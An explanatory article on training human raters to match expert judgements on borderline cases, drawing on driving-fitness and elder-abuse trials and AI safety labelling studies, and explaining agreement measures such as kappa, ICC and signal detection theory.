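# Training human raters to match expert judgements on borderline safety cases

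## What is a borderline safety case, and how is agreement with experts measured?

Expert-anchored training teaches people with less expertise to judge cases as specialists would. Trainees see how experts decided a set of cases, with or without the experts' reasons, and then decide more cases themselves. The strongest trials come from health and social care, where students have practised deciding whether a person is fit to drive or whether an older adult is a victim of financial abuse. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar need when they pay people without specialist training to label the systems' outputs as safe or unsafe.

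Suppose an occupational therapist has to assess a woman who wants to drive again after a stroke. She knows the road rules and handles the car well, but she has had a few minor scrapes in the last twelve months and her eyesight has weakened. Harries, Unsworth and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised controlled trial to test the effectiveness of decision training*, gave occupational therapy students in the UK and Australia 64 similar written cases. Each case combined twelve cues, or pieces of information that may affect the judgement. The student chose one of four recommendations: suspend or cancel the licence, send the driver to rehabilitation, allow driving with conditions such as an automatic car, or leave the licence unrestricted. A driver whose cues all point the same way is easy to classify, but the woman in the example could plausibly be sent to rehabilitation, which means she is unfit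 to drive, or allowed to drive with conditions, which means she is fit.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone, and the chatbot declines to give the steps but explains how to search for them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes this mixture of refusal and help in BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and AI replies with safety labels. Language models serving as annotators disagreed about such replies. Some developers now train models to take a middle ground. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes models that answer requests with both good and bad uses by giving partial help without actionable detail. A rater who has learned to sort replies into refusals and compliance has no obvious label for these answers. The three-level scale in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) has a middle grade, "potentially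 harmful", which includes benign advice that someone could misuse.

### Raters, borderline cases and the expert standard

A rater is a person who judges cases against a standard, for example as safe or unsafe. An overseer watches an AI system at work and decides whether to allow, stop or escalate what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that point to risk, and a rater does the same with a finished output. The overseer also needs the means and the time to intervene.

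A borderline case lies near the line between two decisions, where competent judges hesitate or disagree. To collect such cases, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) sampled prompts that a strong automatic safety filter had got wrong and had people label them. On 225 prompts with independent labels, the raters agreed most at the two ends of the scale, "completely safe" and "completely harmful". When they disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring categories.

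Some disagreement has little to do with where the policy draws the line. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes operational failures, where an annotator judges the user's prompt instead of the reply, from ambiguity in the policy and from differences in values, for instance over sexual content. Clearer instructions may fix operational failures. An ambiguous policy needs a ruling on how it applies, and a set of expert-judged cases is one way to convey such rulings to raters.

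Researchers score raters against an expert standard, which is a judgement taken from one or more experts or from a written rule. Experts sometimes disagree with each other, as three psychiatrists did when they rated AI replies on mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), so someone has to choose a single answer or an average before scoring starts.

Organisations train novices because experts are few. Harries and colleagues count fewer than 40 experienced occupational therapy driver assessors for the UK's 62 million people, compared with more than 400 for Australia's 22 million. They expect demand to rise sharply as the number of older drivers grows. For judging AI outputs, the alternative to a specialist is often a crowd worker. In *SHARD* (2026), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned 12 US dollars an hour for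 choosing the more harmless of two AI replies.

Trainers can explain the experts' judgement policy to novices, meaning how the experts weigh the cues in a case. Researchers usually estimate this policy by regression over many cases. Trainers can also give case feedback, telling novices after each practice judgement what the experts decided and perhaps why. Testing whether the learning generalises requires cases that the rater did not see in training. A test months later can also detect drift, a gradual change in a rater's standard during routine work.

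### Matching experts is not the same as being right

A rater who matches the experts perfectly also repeats their mistakes. In the driving study, Harries and colleagues could not check recommendations against later crashes because the cases did not describe real drivers. They had generated them by combining cue levels in statistical software. They acknowledge the lack of an absolute truth, and they scored students against the mean recommendation of experienced assessors. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014) had the same problem in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, with students of medicine, occupational therapy, social work and physiotherapy. They concede that experts can be consistently wrong and that actual cases with known outcomes would be a better standard.

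Statisticians distinguish reliability, the consistency of a set of judgements, from validity, which requires an outside criterion. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that validity is often hard to assess in radiology because there is no reference standard. Agreement with experts falls between the two, because it uses an outside criterion, but that criterion is other people's judgement. A rise in agreement after training therefore shows that novices adopted the experts' standard, but other evidence is needed to show that the standard prevents crashes or fraud.

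The word "calibrate" is also confusing because it has several meanings. In forecasting, a person is well calibrated when her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so about 80% of the outputs she calls unsafe with 80% confidence are in fact unsafe. This cannot be checked for a rater who only answers yes or no. The students in the elder-abuse study did rate their certainty that abuse was occurring from 0 to 100, but the researchers compared those ratings with the experts' certainty, not with a rate of actual abuse. Harries and colleagues use "calibrated" in that paper to describe professionals who are suitably quick to suspect abuse. In *GuardTrace-VL*, the three specialists calibrated by labelling 50 samples separately and then talking until they agreed. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses the word for AI models that adjust how much they help according to the user's apparent intent. Measurements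 of expert-anchored training almost all concern agreement rather than probabilities.

### Agreement on yes-or-no judgements

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI outputs, experts call 20 unsafe. A rater flags 16 of those 20 and also 16 of the other 80, so she matches the experts on 16 + 64 = 80 outputs. Her percentage agreement, the number of matching answers divided by the number of cases, is 80%. A rater who marked every output safe without reading any would also get 80%.

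Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept the same rate of flagging but scattered the flags at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the chance agreement. The experts flag 20% of the outputs and the rater flags 32%. By chance, both would flag 0.20 × 0.32 = 6.4% of the outputs and both would pass 0.80 × 0.68 = 54.4%, so Pₑ is 0.608. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.608) / 0.392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the rater who passes everything gets 0.

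Kappa also has a weakness, because it varies with prevalence, the share of unsafe cases among all the cases a rater sees. If a rater catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, her percentage agreement is 80% whatever the prevalence. Her kappa, however, is 0.60 when half the outputs are unsafe and 0.22 when only 5% are. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* contains an extreme example. Eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027, because nearly all the answers were alike. (That study used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters.) Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies allow only broad comparison. They describe an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which depends less on prevalence, though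 its values do not mean the same as kappa's.

Small samples also make agreement hard to measure precisely. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two internet-industry professionals judged the outputs of AI agents that operate phones, and they agreed on 85% of 40 borderline outputs. The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.57 to 0.91 for those outputs and 0.69 to 0.87 for 158 representative outputs. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the borderline outputs were harder to agree on.

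### Agreement on graded scales

When raters grade on a scale, as many tasks require, percentage agreement depends on what counts as a match. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, reports 49.6% exact agreement between people on how helpful an agent was. Counting ratings one step apart as matches raises the figure to 68.2%. For ratings of how risky the agent's tool calls were, the two figures are 91.5% and 91.7%. Without the share of calls that were risky, a reader cannot tell how much of the agreement on risk came from easy, harmless calls.

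Correlation with expert ratings measures whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores. The usual formula is r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ s_y), the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding the same amount to all of a rater's scores doesn't change it. If a student places every driver exactly one category more leniently than the experts do, the correlation is 1 even though the student and the experts never agree. This matters for the elder-abuse trial, whose first analysis correlated students' ratings with experts' ratings. Before training, the students' mean certainty of abuse was about 58 out of 100 and the experts' mean on the same scenarios was about 71, a difference that a correlation coefficient would not reflect.

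The mean signed difference does register it. For each case one subtracts the expert rating from the rater's, then averages over all n cases:

D = Σ(rater's rating − expert rating) / n

On the driving scale, where 1 means suspension and 4 an unrestricted licence, a positive D means the rater was more lenient than the experts. But opposite errors cancel. A student who leaves the licence unrestricted for a driver the experts would suspend (+3), and suspends one they would leave unrestricted (−3), has a D of zero despite making two of the largest possible errors. Errors cancelled in a milder way in the driving trial. After training, the students' average D was −0.02, very close to the experts, but the median student's was −0.22, and the standard deviation between students had risen from 0.41 to 0.56.

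Averaging the absolute errors prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out. A Bland–Altman plot also avoids this problem by plotting the difference between each pair of ratings against their average. Geijer and colleagues show a data set in which one rater scored higher than the other at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end. The correlation was 0.94, and the pattern was clear only in the Bland–Altman plot.

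The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = V(cases) / [V(cases) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V stands for variance. This is the absolute-agreement form, which falls when one rater is uniformly stricter than another. The consistency form leaves out V(raters), so it is unaffected by that difference. A published ICC may also describe a single rater or the average of several, and the average can be high when the single-rater ICC is low. Geijer and colleagues insist that researchers state these choices, since the ICC can't be interpreted without them. The ICC also depends on how varied the cases are. With an error variance of 0.25 and no differences between raters, it is 0.80 when the cases have a variance of 1 and 0.50 when they have a variance of 0.25. A test made up only of borderline cases will therefore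 produce a lower ICC than a more varied test, even if the raters' errors are no bigger.

### Discrimination and threshold

A rater can disagree with experts because she cannot tell unsafe cases from safe ones, or because she can but uses a different threshold for flagging them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two separately, using the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The hit rate H is the share of cases experts judged unsafe that she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the remaining cases that she flags. The theory assumes that she flags a case when the evidence of danger she perceives in it exceeds her threshold. It also assumes that this evidence is stronger on average for unsafe cases, but that some safe cases seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones.

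Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for unsafe cases and the average for safe ones. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell the two apart. The threshold measure, c, is zero when the rater favours neither answer, negative when she leans towards flagging and positive when she leans towards passing. Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. The rater in the invented example has H = 16/20 = 0.80 and F = 16/80 = 0.20. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0.

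Her threshold can now change while her discrimination stays the same. The figures below are rounded to whole outputs, and the signed difference counts a flag as 1 and a pass as 0.

| Threshold | Unsafe outputs flagged (of 20) | Safe outputs flagged (of 80) | Agreement | Kappa | Mean signed difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = +0.5 | 13 | 7 | 86% | 0.56 | 0 | 1.68 |
| c = 0 | 16 | 16 | 80% | 0.49 | +0.12 | 1.68 |
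| c = −0.5 | 18 | 29 | 69% | 0.36 | +0.27 | 1.68 |

Lowering the threshold to −0.5 cuts the missed unsafe outputs from four to two but worsens both agreement and kappa. Raising it to +0.5 improves both and brings the mean signed difference to zero, because the rater now flags 20 outputs, the same number as the experts, but she misses seven of the 20 unsafe ones. Safe outputs are four times as common here, so errors on them dominate any overall score. A trainer who chose the training method with the highest agreement could therefore end up with raters who miss more unsafe outputs.

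The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so the formulas alone cannot determine it. Harries and colleagues describe this balance in elder abuse, where a missed case lets the abuse continue and a mistaken allegation can damage an older person's support when the suspect is also the carer.

Accuracy alone does not show any of this. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two hypothetical people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′ of 2. Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two forensic analysts may perform equally well even though their different AI support tools have led them to demand different amounts of evidence.

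Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence for safe and unsafe cases follows normal curves of equal width, and that this assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers. A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 also makes z infinite, so researchers commonly move the rate half a case away from the extreme, for example from 20/20 to 19.5/20. Such extremes are likely in short tests. In the elder-abuse trial, only five of the 15 scenarios that students judged after training counted as abuse, so each one accounted for 20 percentage points of the hit rate.

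Graded answers allow a more robust measure. Four ordered recommendations can be split into two groups at three points, and each split gives its own pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the rater would pick out the unsafe case if shown one unsafe and one safe case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The driving trial used a version called A_z, which assumes normal distributions but lets their widths differ. The elder-abuse trial used A′, which estimates the area from a single pair of rates.

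All the signal-detection measures require a yes-or-no expert standard, so when experts give graded ratings, researchers have to choose a cutoff. In the elder-abuse trial, a scenario counted as abuse only if the experts' mean certainty exceeded about 73 out of 100, a cutoff derived from the experts' own average. A scenario with a mean of 70 therefore counted as "no risk", and a student who flagged it was scored as making a false alarm.

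## Whose judgement sets the standard when experts disagree?

Anyone who trains raters from expert judgements has to turn the experts' disagreements into a standard. Suppose half of a panel of driving assessors would send a driver to rehabilitation and the other half would let her drive with conditions. On the driving trial's four-point scale, these answers count as 2 and 3, so the panel's mean is 2.5. This score is exactly on the line between unfit and fit, but no assessor gave it and no student can choose it. A panel that splits evenly between suspending the licence and leaving it unrestricted also has a mean of 2.5.

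### Ways of making a standard

In their two trials, Harries and colleagues scored the driving students against the mean recommendation of 45 assessors and the elder-abuse students against the mean certainty of 33 professionals. Averaging assumes that each case has one right answer and that experts' errors scatter around it independently, so they cancel as the panel grows. Averaging does not remove an error that the whole panel shares, and the mean is hard to interpret when the panel holds two opposed views. Majority voting, the usual equivalent for safe-or-unsafe labels, makes a similar assumption and discards the minority's answer altogether.

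Experts can also discuss disputed cases until they agree. This assumes that they differ because somebody overlooked something, and that the better argument wins rather than the more senior speaker. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) describe a project by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent, focusing on examples where AI models had contradicted the existing labels. The experts' kappa was 0.486 when they worked separately and 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. The higher figure is weak evidence of reliability, because people who have just settled their differences are bound to agree. A stronger test would be to have them judge new cases separately. Discussion also suits questions of fact better than questions of acceptable risk, because one expert can often show the other the evidence.

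With adjudication, two experts judge every case and a third person, often more senior, decides the ones they dispute. This assumes that the adjudicator knows better than the other two, or at least has the authority to decide. The method is quick, but the disputed cases are mostly the borderline ones, so one person's judgement sets the standard for those cases.

A written policy moves authority from people to a text. This works if the text covers the case and its readers interpret it the same way. Even then, experts may not follow it. Harries and colleagues cite an Australian licensing authority's audit of 46 occupational therapists who assessed drivers. The competency standards there call for an automatic fail in some situations where the driving instructor has to intervene, but 10% of the therapists still passed clients in those situations. The reason for the recommendation was unclear in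 a quarter of cases.

Finally, researchers can keep every expert's answer and record, for example, that two out of three called an output unsafe. This assumes that the disagreements are informative and that whoever uses the labels can work with more than one answer. Thomas and colleagues describe a related scheme, by Arhin and colleagues, for labelling offensive messages. Each message gets three labels. One records whether it contains offensive words in any context, another allows a more lenient reading, and the third records how it would come across if it were sent by a member of the group it mentions. The scheme didn't always raise agreement between annotators, but its labels matched those of existing toxicity classifiers more closely.

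Many projects mix these methods. The driving team averaged the assessors' ratings to score students, but an expert panel and an advisory board debated the regression results before settling the judgement policy that students would learn.

### Choosing experts when nobody knows the right answers

All of these methods need experts to start with. Unsworth, Harries and Davies (2015), in *Using Social Judgment Theory method to examine how experienced occupational therapy driver assessors use information*, accepted anyone who had assessed at least 30 clients. They invited 208 assessors and 45 took part. Experience is easy to check, but Harries and colleagues point out in their elder-abuse paper that neither long experience nor a senior post guarantees expertise. They therefore chose their experts by performance, using the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

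CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here means how much a judge's ratings vary from one case to another. Unlike the d′ of signal detection theory, it needs no expert standard. Inconsistency is how much the ratings vary when the judge sees the same case again. An expert should respond to changes in the facts and rate the same facts the same way, so a high index is a good sign.

In the invented example below, three social workers see each of three scenarios twice and rate their certainty of abuse from 0 to 100 each time. Discrimination is the variance of a social worker's three scenario averages, multiplied by two because each scenario is rated twice. Inconsistency is the variance of a social worker's two ratings of the same scenario, averaged over the three scenarios.

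| Judge | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20, 30 | 50, 50 | 80, 70 | 1,250 | 33 | 37.5 |
| Ben | 30, 60 | 70, 40 | 50, 80 | 200 | 450 | 0.4 |
| Carol | 80, 70 | 50, 50 | 20, 30 | 1,250 | 33 | 37.5 |

Ben's two ratings of the same scenario differ by 30 points, more than his averages differ between scenarios, so his index is low. Anna and Carol have identical indices although they rank the scenarios in opposite orders. If scenario 3 is the real case of abuse, Carol is consistently wrong, but this doesn't lower her index. A rater with a less extreme fault, such as judging every client by age alone, might also score well.

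The index may also favour decisive people. A professional who finds a case evenly balanced and rates it 40 one week and 60 the next scores lower than a colleague who always rates it 80, although hesitation may be the more accurate response to a borderline case.

Harries and colleagues selected the 33 people with the highest indices from a sample of 152 health and social care professionals. The 33 had between two and 35 years in their profession, so the selection included some people whom an experience requirement would have excluded. Harries and colleagues say the result is as secure as is feasible without an outside criterion. It shows that these professionals had stable policies and responded to the facts, but it does not show that their policies were right.

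### Driving assessors who nearly all agreed

Unsworth and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.97 among the 45 driving assessors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 0.98. Their abstract does not name the form of the coefficient, but the later trial paper by Harries and colleagues labels it ICC(2,1), the absolute-agreement form for a single rater.

Taken literally, an ICC of 0.97 means the assessors were almost unanimous. The research team's own ratings put eight of the 64 cases at each end of the scale and 48 in the two middle categories. If those 48 were split evenly, the variance between cases would be 0.75. At that ICC, all differences between assessors would add a variance of only about 0.02, which is roughly what would result if, on every case, 44 assessors chose the same category and one chose a neighbouring category. Hardly any of the cases would then be borderline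 in the sense of dividing competent judges.

The figure would be less surprising if it described the average of all 45 assessors. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability R of an average of k raters into the reliability of one:

r = R / [k − (k − 1)R] = 0.97 / (45 − 44 × 0.97) ≈ 0.42

The published label supports the single-rater reading, but the gap between 0.97 and 0.42 is large enough to justify checking the raw ratings. The mean of 45 assessors is a stable target for scoring students under either reading, but the readings differ on how close to that target one competent person could be expected to come.

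The design of the cases also made agreement easier. Each case described its cues in words, at one of three levels, and level three was always the most favourable to driving. The assessors therefore didn't have to watch anyone drive or decide for themselves whether a client's vehicle handling was poor. Two experienced assessors had also helped to cut the original 81 cases to 64 by removing those that were unlikely to occur in practice.

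Unsworth and colleagues describe earlier studies in which agreement was lower. Forty occupational therapists who judged 90 mental health referrals reached a coefficient of concordance of 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Thirteen teams who decided where 50 rehabilitation clients should live after discharge reached an ICC of 0.67. But agreement on real cases can also be high. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* reports an ICC of 0.94 for occupational therapists who rated drivers on a ten-point safety scale after 50 minutes on the road. The therapists followed a standard test protocol, which probably helped.

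Assessors can also agree on recommendations without agreeing on reasons. In an earlier Australian study, 56 driving assessors ranked the cues by importance, and their rankings varied widely. If trainers explain the panel's recommendations instead of only presenting them, they have to decide whose reasons to teach.

### Psychiatrists who disagreed about AI replies

The mental health study found much less agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the user messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, addiction, eating disorders and other conditions.

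In a 90-minute session, the psychiatrists went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. They then worked alone, giving each reply eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without knowing which model had produced it. Two scores covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six covered quality, including empathy, correctness and clarity about the AI's limits, which the researchers called "boundaries".

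The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC for boundaries only to 0.223, so even the panel's mean did not reliably show which replies handled boundaries well.

Most of the disagreement on boundaries came from one psychiatrist, Expert C, who gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Expert A used scores from 3 to 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4. In a later interview, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

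Jafari and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C stressed cultural context. They regard all three outlooks as legitimate and argue that the mean of such scores does not match any one expert's clinical judgement.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, their scores lay on average 0.60 points from their mean for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. This difference of 0.14 points is modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. The authors emphasise suicide and self-harm, which account for seven of the ten most disputed replies, but the average distance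 from the mean was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for either of those topics.

Clinical philosophy may not be the only reason the coefficients were low. Mean scores for severity of harm lay between 3.9 and 4.7, and the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so the psychiatrists seem to have considered most replies fairly safe. An ICC is lower when the rated items are this similar, so the psychiatrists might have agreed better on a set with more dangerous replies. Each psychiatrist also rated every reply only once, so it is impossible to tell how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

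The paper's account of Expert C also conflicts with the printed rubric. Under that rubric, higher harm scores mean less harm, so C's high scores mean that C found the replies less harmful than the other two experts did. The paper treats the scores as a sign that C saw more danger, which would fit C's severity elsewhere. C may have held the coherent view that the replies lacked a proper disclaimer but were unlikely to hurt anyone.

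Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States and chosen partly for their different backgrounds, cannot represent the profession, and the authors present their result as proof that such disagreement exists. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* adds that more than 100 psychiatrists polled by the researchers at a conference split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, but it gives no figures for the split. Psychiatrists also show low agreement on some diagnoses, with kappa ranging from 0.20 to 0.78 in the field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual.

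### Agreement on borderline phone-agent outputs

In the phone-agent study *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two professionals agreed far more often. They saw the user's instruction, the screen, the agent's proposed action and a written protocol for what the agent could do without asking the user again. They labelled each action safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful, without seeing each other's answers or the model's name.

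| Outputs | Number | Agreement | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

The intervals overlap, but even the lower bound for borderline cases is a respectable level of agreement. The written protocol probably helped, because it settled in advance the kind of question that divided the psychiatrists. The task was also easier in one respect, because many labels recorded whether the agent had pressed a relevant button at all, and two people can agree on that without sharing any view about safety.

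### Working out which rule a rater follows

When raters disagree, it helps to know what rule each is applying. Asking them takes time, and people often can't describe their decision process accurately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* therefore infers each rater's rule from their labels. Software detects which of several hundred concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. A simple model then learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead each rater to answer "unsafe".

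In tests on five AI annotators, these models predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on unseen texts, so the abstract's figure of more than 80% holds for only some annotators. But when the researchers told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules differed on exactly those topics.

The researchers then turned to DICES, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people and labelled separately by safety experts. Some people had mistakenly judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy was unclear on whether they were.

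Other differences followed age or education. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would hide this difference. The inferred rules only describe patterns in the labels, and the authors warn against using them to predict what any individual will think.

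### One rule or preserved disagreement?

Researchers call an annotation task prescriptive if raters must apply a given rule, and descriptive if it asks for their own views. They disagree about which kind of task safety labelling should be.

The best argument for a single rule is fairness to the people affected. Whether a driver keeps her licence should not depend on which assessor she meets, and Unsworth and colleagues link agreement between assessors to equitable treatment of clients. A single rule also makes a label meaningful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* labelled 200 actions proposed by Gemini 3.1 Pro under two protocols. Under the strict protocol 7.5% were unsafe, and under a minimal one 34% were. For example, sending a drafted message is acceptable if the user asked the agent to send it, but not if the user asked only for a draft. Raters who have to guess the rule may label the same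 action differently because they guessed different rules.

The argument on the other side is that someone has to choose any single rule. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice that looks like a neutral calculation. A strict standard for disclaimers may stop some users from relying too much on a chatbot, but it may also drive away people who have no other source of help. Averaging Expert A's scores with Expert C's sets a compromise between these risks that neither psychiatrist has defended. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, since their experts had already had a calibration session and differed on principle. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and longer discussion might simply produce conformity. The researchers would rather have experts declare their clinical outlook before they start scoring, and keep the scores separate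 by outlook.

The boundaries scores are the study's strongest evidence for this position, but a better rubric might have removed part of that disagreement. Level 2 covers replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends seeing a professional has no obvious place on the scale, and A accepted replies of this kind while C did not. Scoring the disclaimer and overstepping separately would probably have brought the psychiatrists closer together. They would still have differed on whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, but a service can decide that for itself without proving either of them wrong. The authors concede that further calibration might address some of the differences.

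The two positions are also closer in practice than in theory. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits it. This amounts to choosing one rule for each setting. Raters can then learn that rule, while the people who write it keep the record of disagreement and consult it when they revise the rule. Choosing a rule for general-purpose chatbots is harder, because nobody knows in advance whether the next user will be curious or in crisis.

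### What a trainee can be expected to match

Disagreement among experts limits what training can achieve. If two experts agree on 85% of borderline outputs, a trainee who agrees with either of them 85% of the time does as well as the other expert. Requiring her to reach 95% agreement with one expert would mean asking her to copy that person's habits.

How closely a trainer can expect trainees to match the standard depends on how the standard was made. In the phone-agent study, the two professionals differed on six of the 40 borderline outputs, so they agreed on 85%. If the adjudicator had sided with one of them each time, they would have matched the final labels on an average of 92.5% of outputs. Averaging experts' ratings also produces a standard that individuals match more closely than they match each other. If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.42, an equally skilled newcomer's ratings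 will correlate at about 0.54 with the mean of three experts and 0.64 with the mean of 45, provided that everyone's ratings vary to the same degree. A fair benchmark is therefore each expert's agreement with the combined answers of the rest of the panel. A trainee could exceed it by staying closer to the common view than individual experts do, but a trainer has no reason to expect this.

Trainees also learn poorly from disputed cases when the trainer presents them as settled. Suppose a trainee practises on the psychiatrists' cases and receives A's answer on one reply and C's on the next. She will see similar replies earn a 4 and then a 2, and she cannot learn a rule from that. If she receives only C's answers, she will learn a rule but may mistake it for the whole profession's view.

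A trainer can sort disputed cases by cause. If an expert misread the case, the trainer can teach the corrected answer, and if the policy was unclear, the trainer can teach the ruling that settled it. If experts differ on principle, the trainer can show the reasons on each side and either accept both answers or teach trainees to refer such cases upwards. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend human review or more cautious behaviour by the AI system when disagreement is strong. Referral works only if such cases are fairly rare, because when experts split on nearly every reply, as they did on boundaries, it returns the decisions to the people who could not agree.

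To find the undecided cases, the trainer needs each expert's answer from before any discussion or adjudication. The final labels alone don't show whether the experts were unanimous or split two to one.

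## Can novices learn from a summary of how experts decide?

Once a trainer has settled on a standard, novices could learn it by reading dozens of expert-judged cases, but this takes time and they may infer the wrong pattern. Harries and several teams of colleagues tested a quicker method in randomised trials. They estimated statistically how experts weigh the cues in a case, summarised the result in text and charts, and checked whether students who read the summary judged more like the experts.

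Asking the experts to describe their policies would have been simpler but less reliable. Harries (2004), in *Occupational therapists’ judgement of referral priorities*, studied 40 British occupational therapists who prioritised referrals to community mental health services. The weights they said they gave the cues correlated only moderately with the weights estimated from their decisions (0.61 on average), so a lesson based on interviews alone would have taught a somewhat different policy from the one they followed.

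### From expert judgements to a short lesson

The method, judgement analysis, starts with a list of cues. For elder financial abuse, the researchers interviewed 43 health and social care professionals and chose seven cues: who raised the concern, the type of financial problem, and the older person's age, gender, mental capacity, physical capacity and living circumstances. The driving team adapted its 12 cues from an earlier study by Unsworth and debated them with assessors from several countries.

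The researchers then give each cue a few levels and combine the levels into written cases, or vignettes. Twelve cues with three levels each allow 3¹² = 531,441 different drivers, too many for anyone to judge. A fractional factorial design picks a small subset in which the cues vary almost independently. In the driving study, no two cues had a correlation of 0.2 or more. This matters because cues often occur together in real life. If drivers with poor eyesight also tend to have poor physical skills, nobody can tell which cue led experts to reject them.

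A drawback of this method is that the vignettes are somewhat artificial. In *Using judgement analysis to identify dietitians’ referral prioritisation*, a patient's potassium could only be "abnormal", because "high" or "low" would have made some of the random combinations unrealistic. The paper also acknowledges that real referrals contain types of information that the vignettes left out.

Next, experts judge every vignette, and the researchers fit a regression to their judgements:

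Ŷ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Each X is the level of a cue, and each b is the change in the predicted judgement when that cue moves up one level and the others stay the same. Harries and colleagues found that seven of the 12 driving cues significantly influenced the assessors' mean recommendation, while the other five (age, medical prognosis, residence, driving needs and driving history) did not. The driving instructor's interventions had the most influence, followed by vehicle handling and knowledge of road law.

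Finally, the researchers turn the regression into a lesson. In Harries's thesis, students learn that the best therapists used only three of the nine cues in a referral. A bar chart shows that the reason for referral carried nearly twice the weight of the diagnosis, which carried four times the weight of any history of violence. Other charts show the priority for each level of a cue. For example, a request to assess someone's physical and psychological needs ranks high, and a request to monitor new medication ranks low.

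The lesson also gives reasons for the weights. Monitoring medication is normally a psychiatric nurse's job, and schizophrenia tends to affect people's daily functioning for longer than anxiety or depression does. Regression cannot supply such reasons. Harries drew them from therapists' comments on questionnaires and in telephone calls, and the lesson hedges several of them with "may" or "probably". The evidence for the weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanations.

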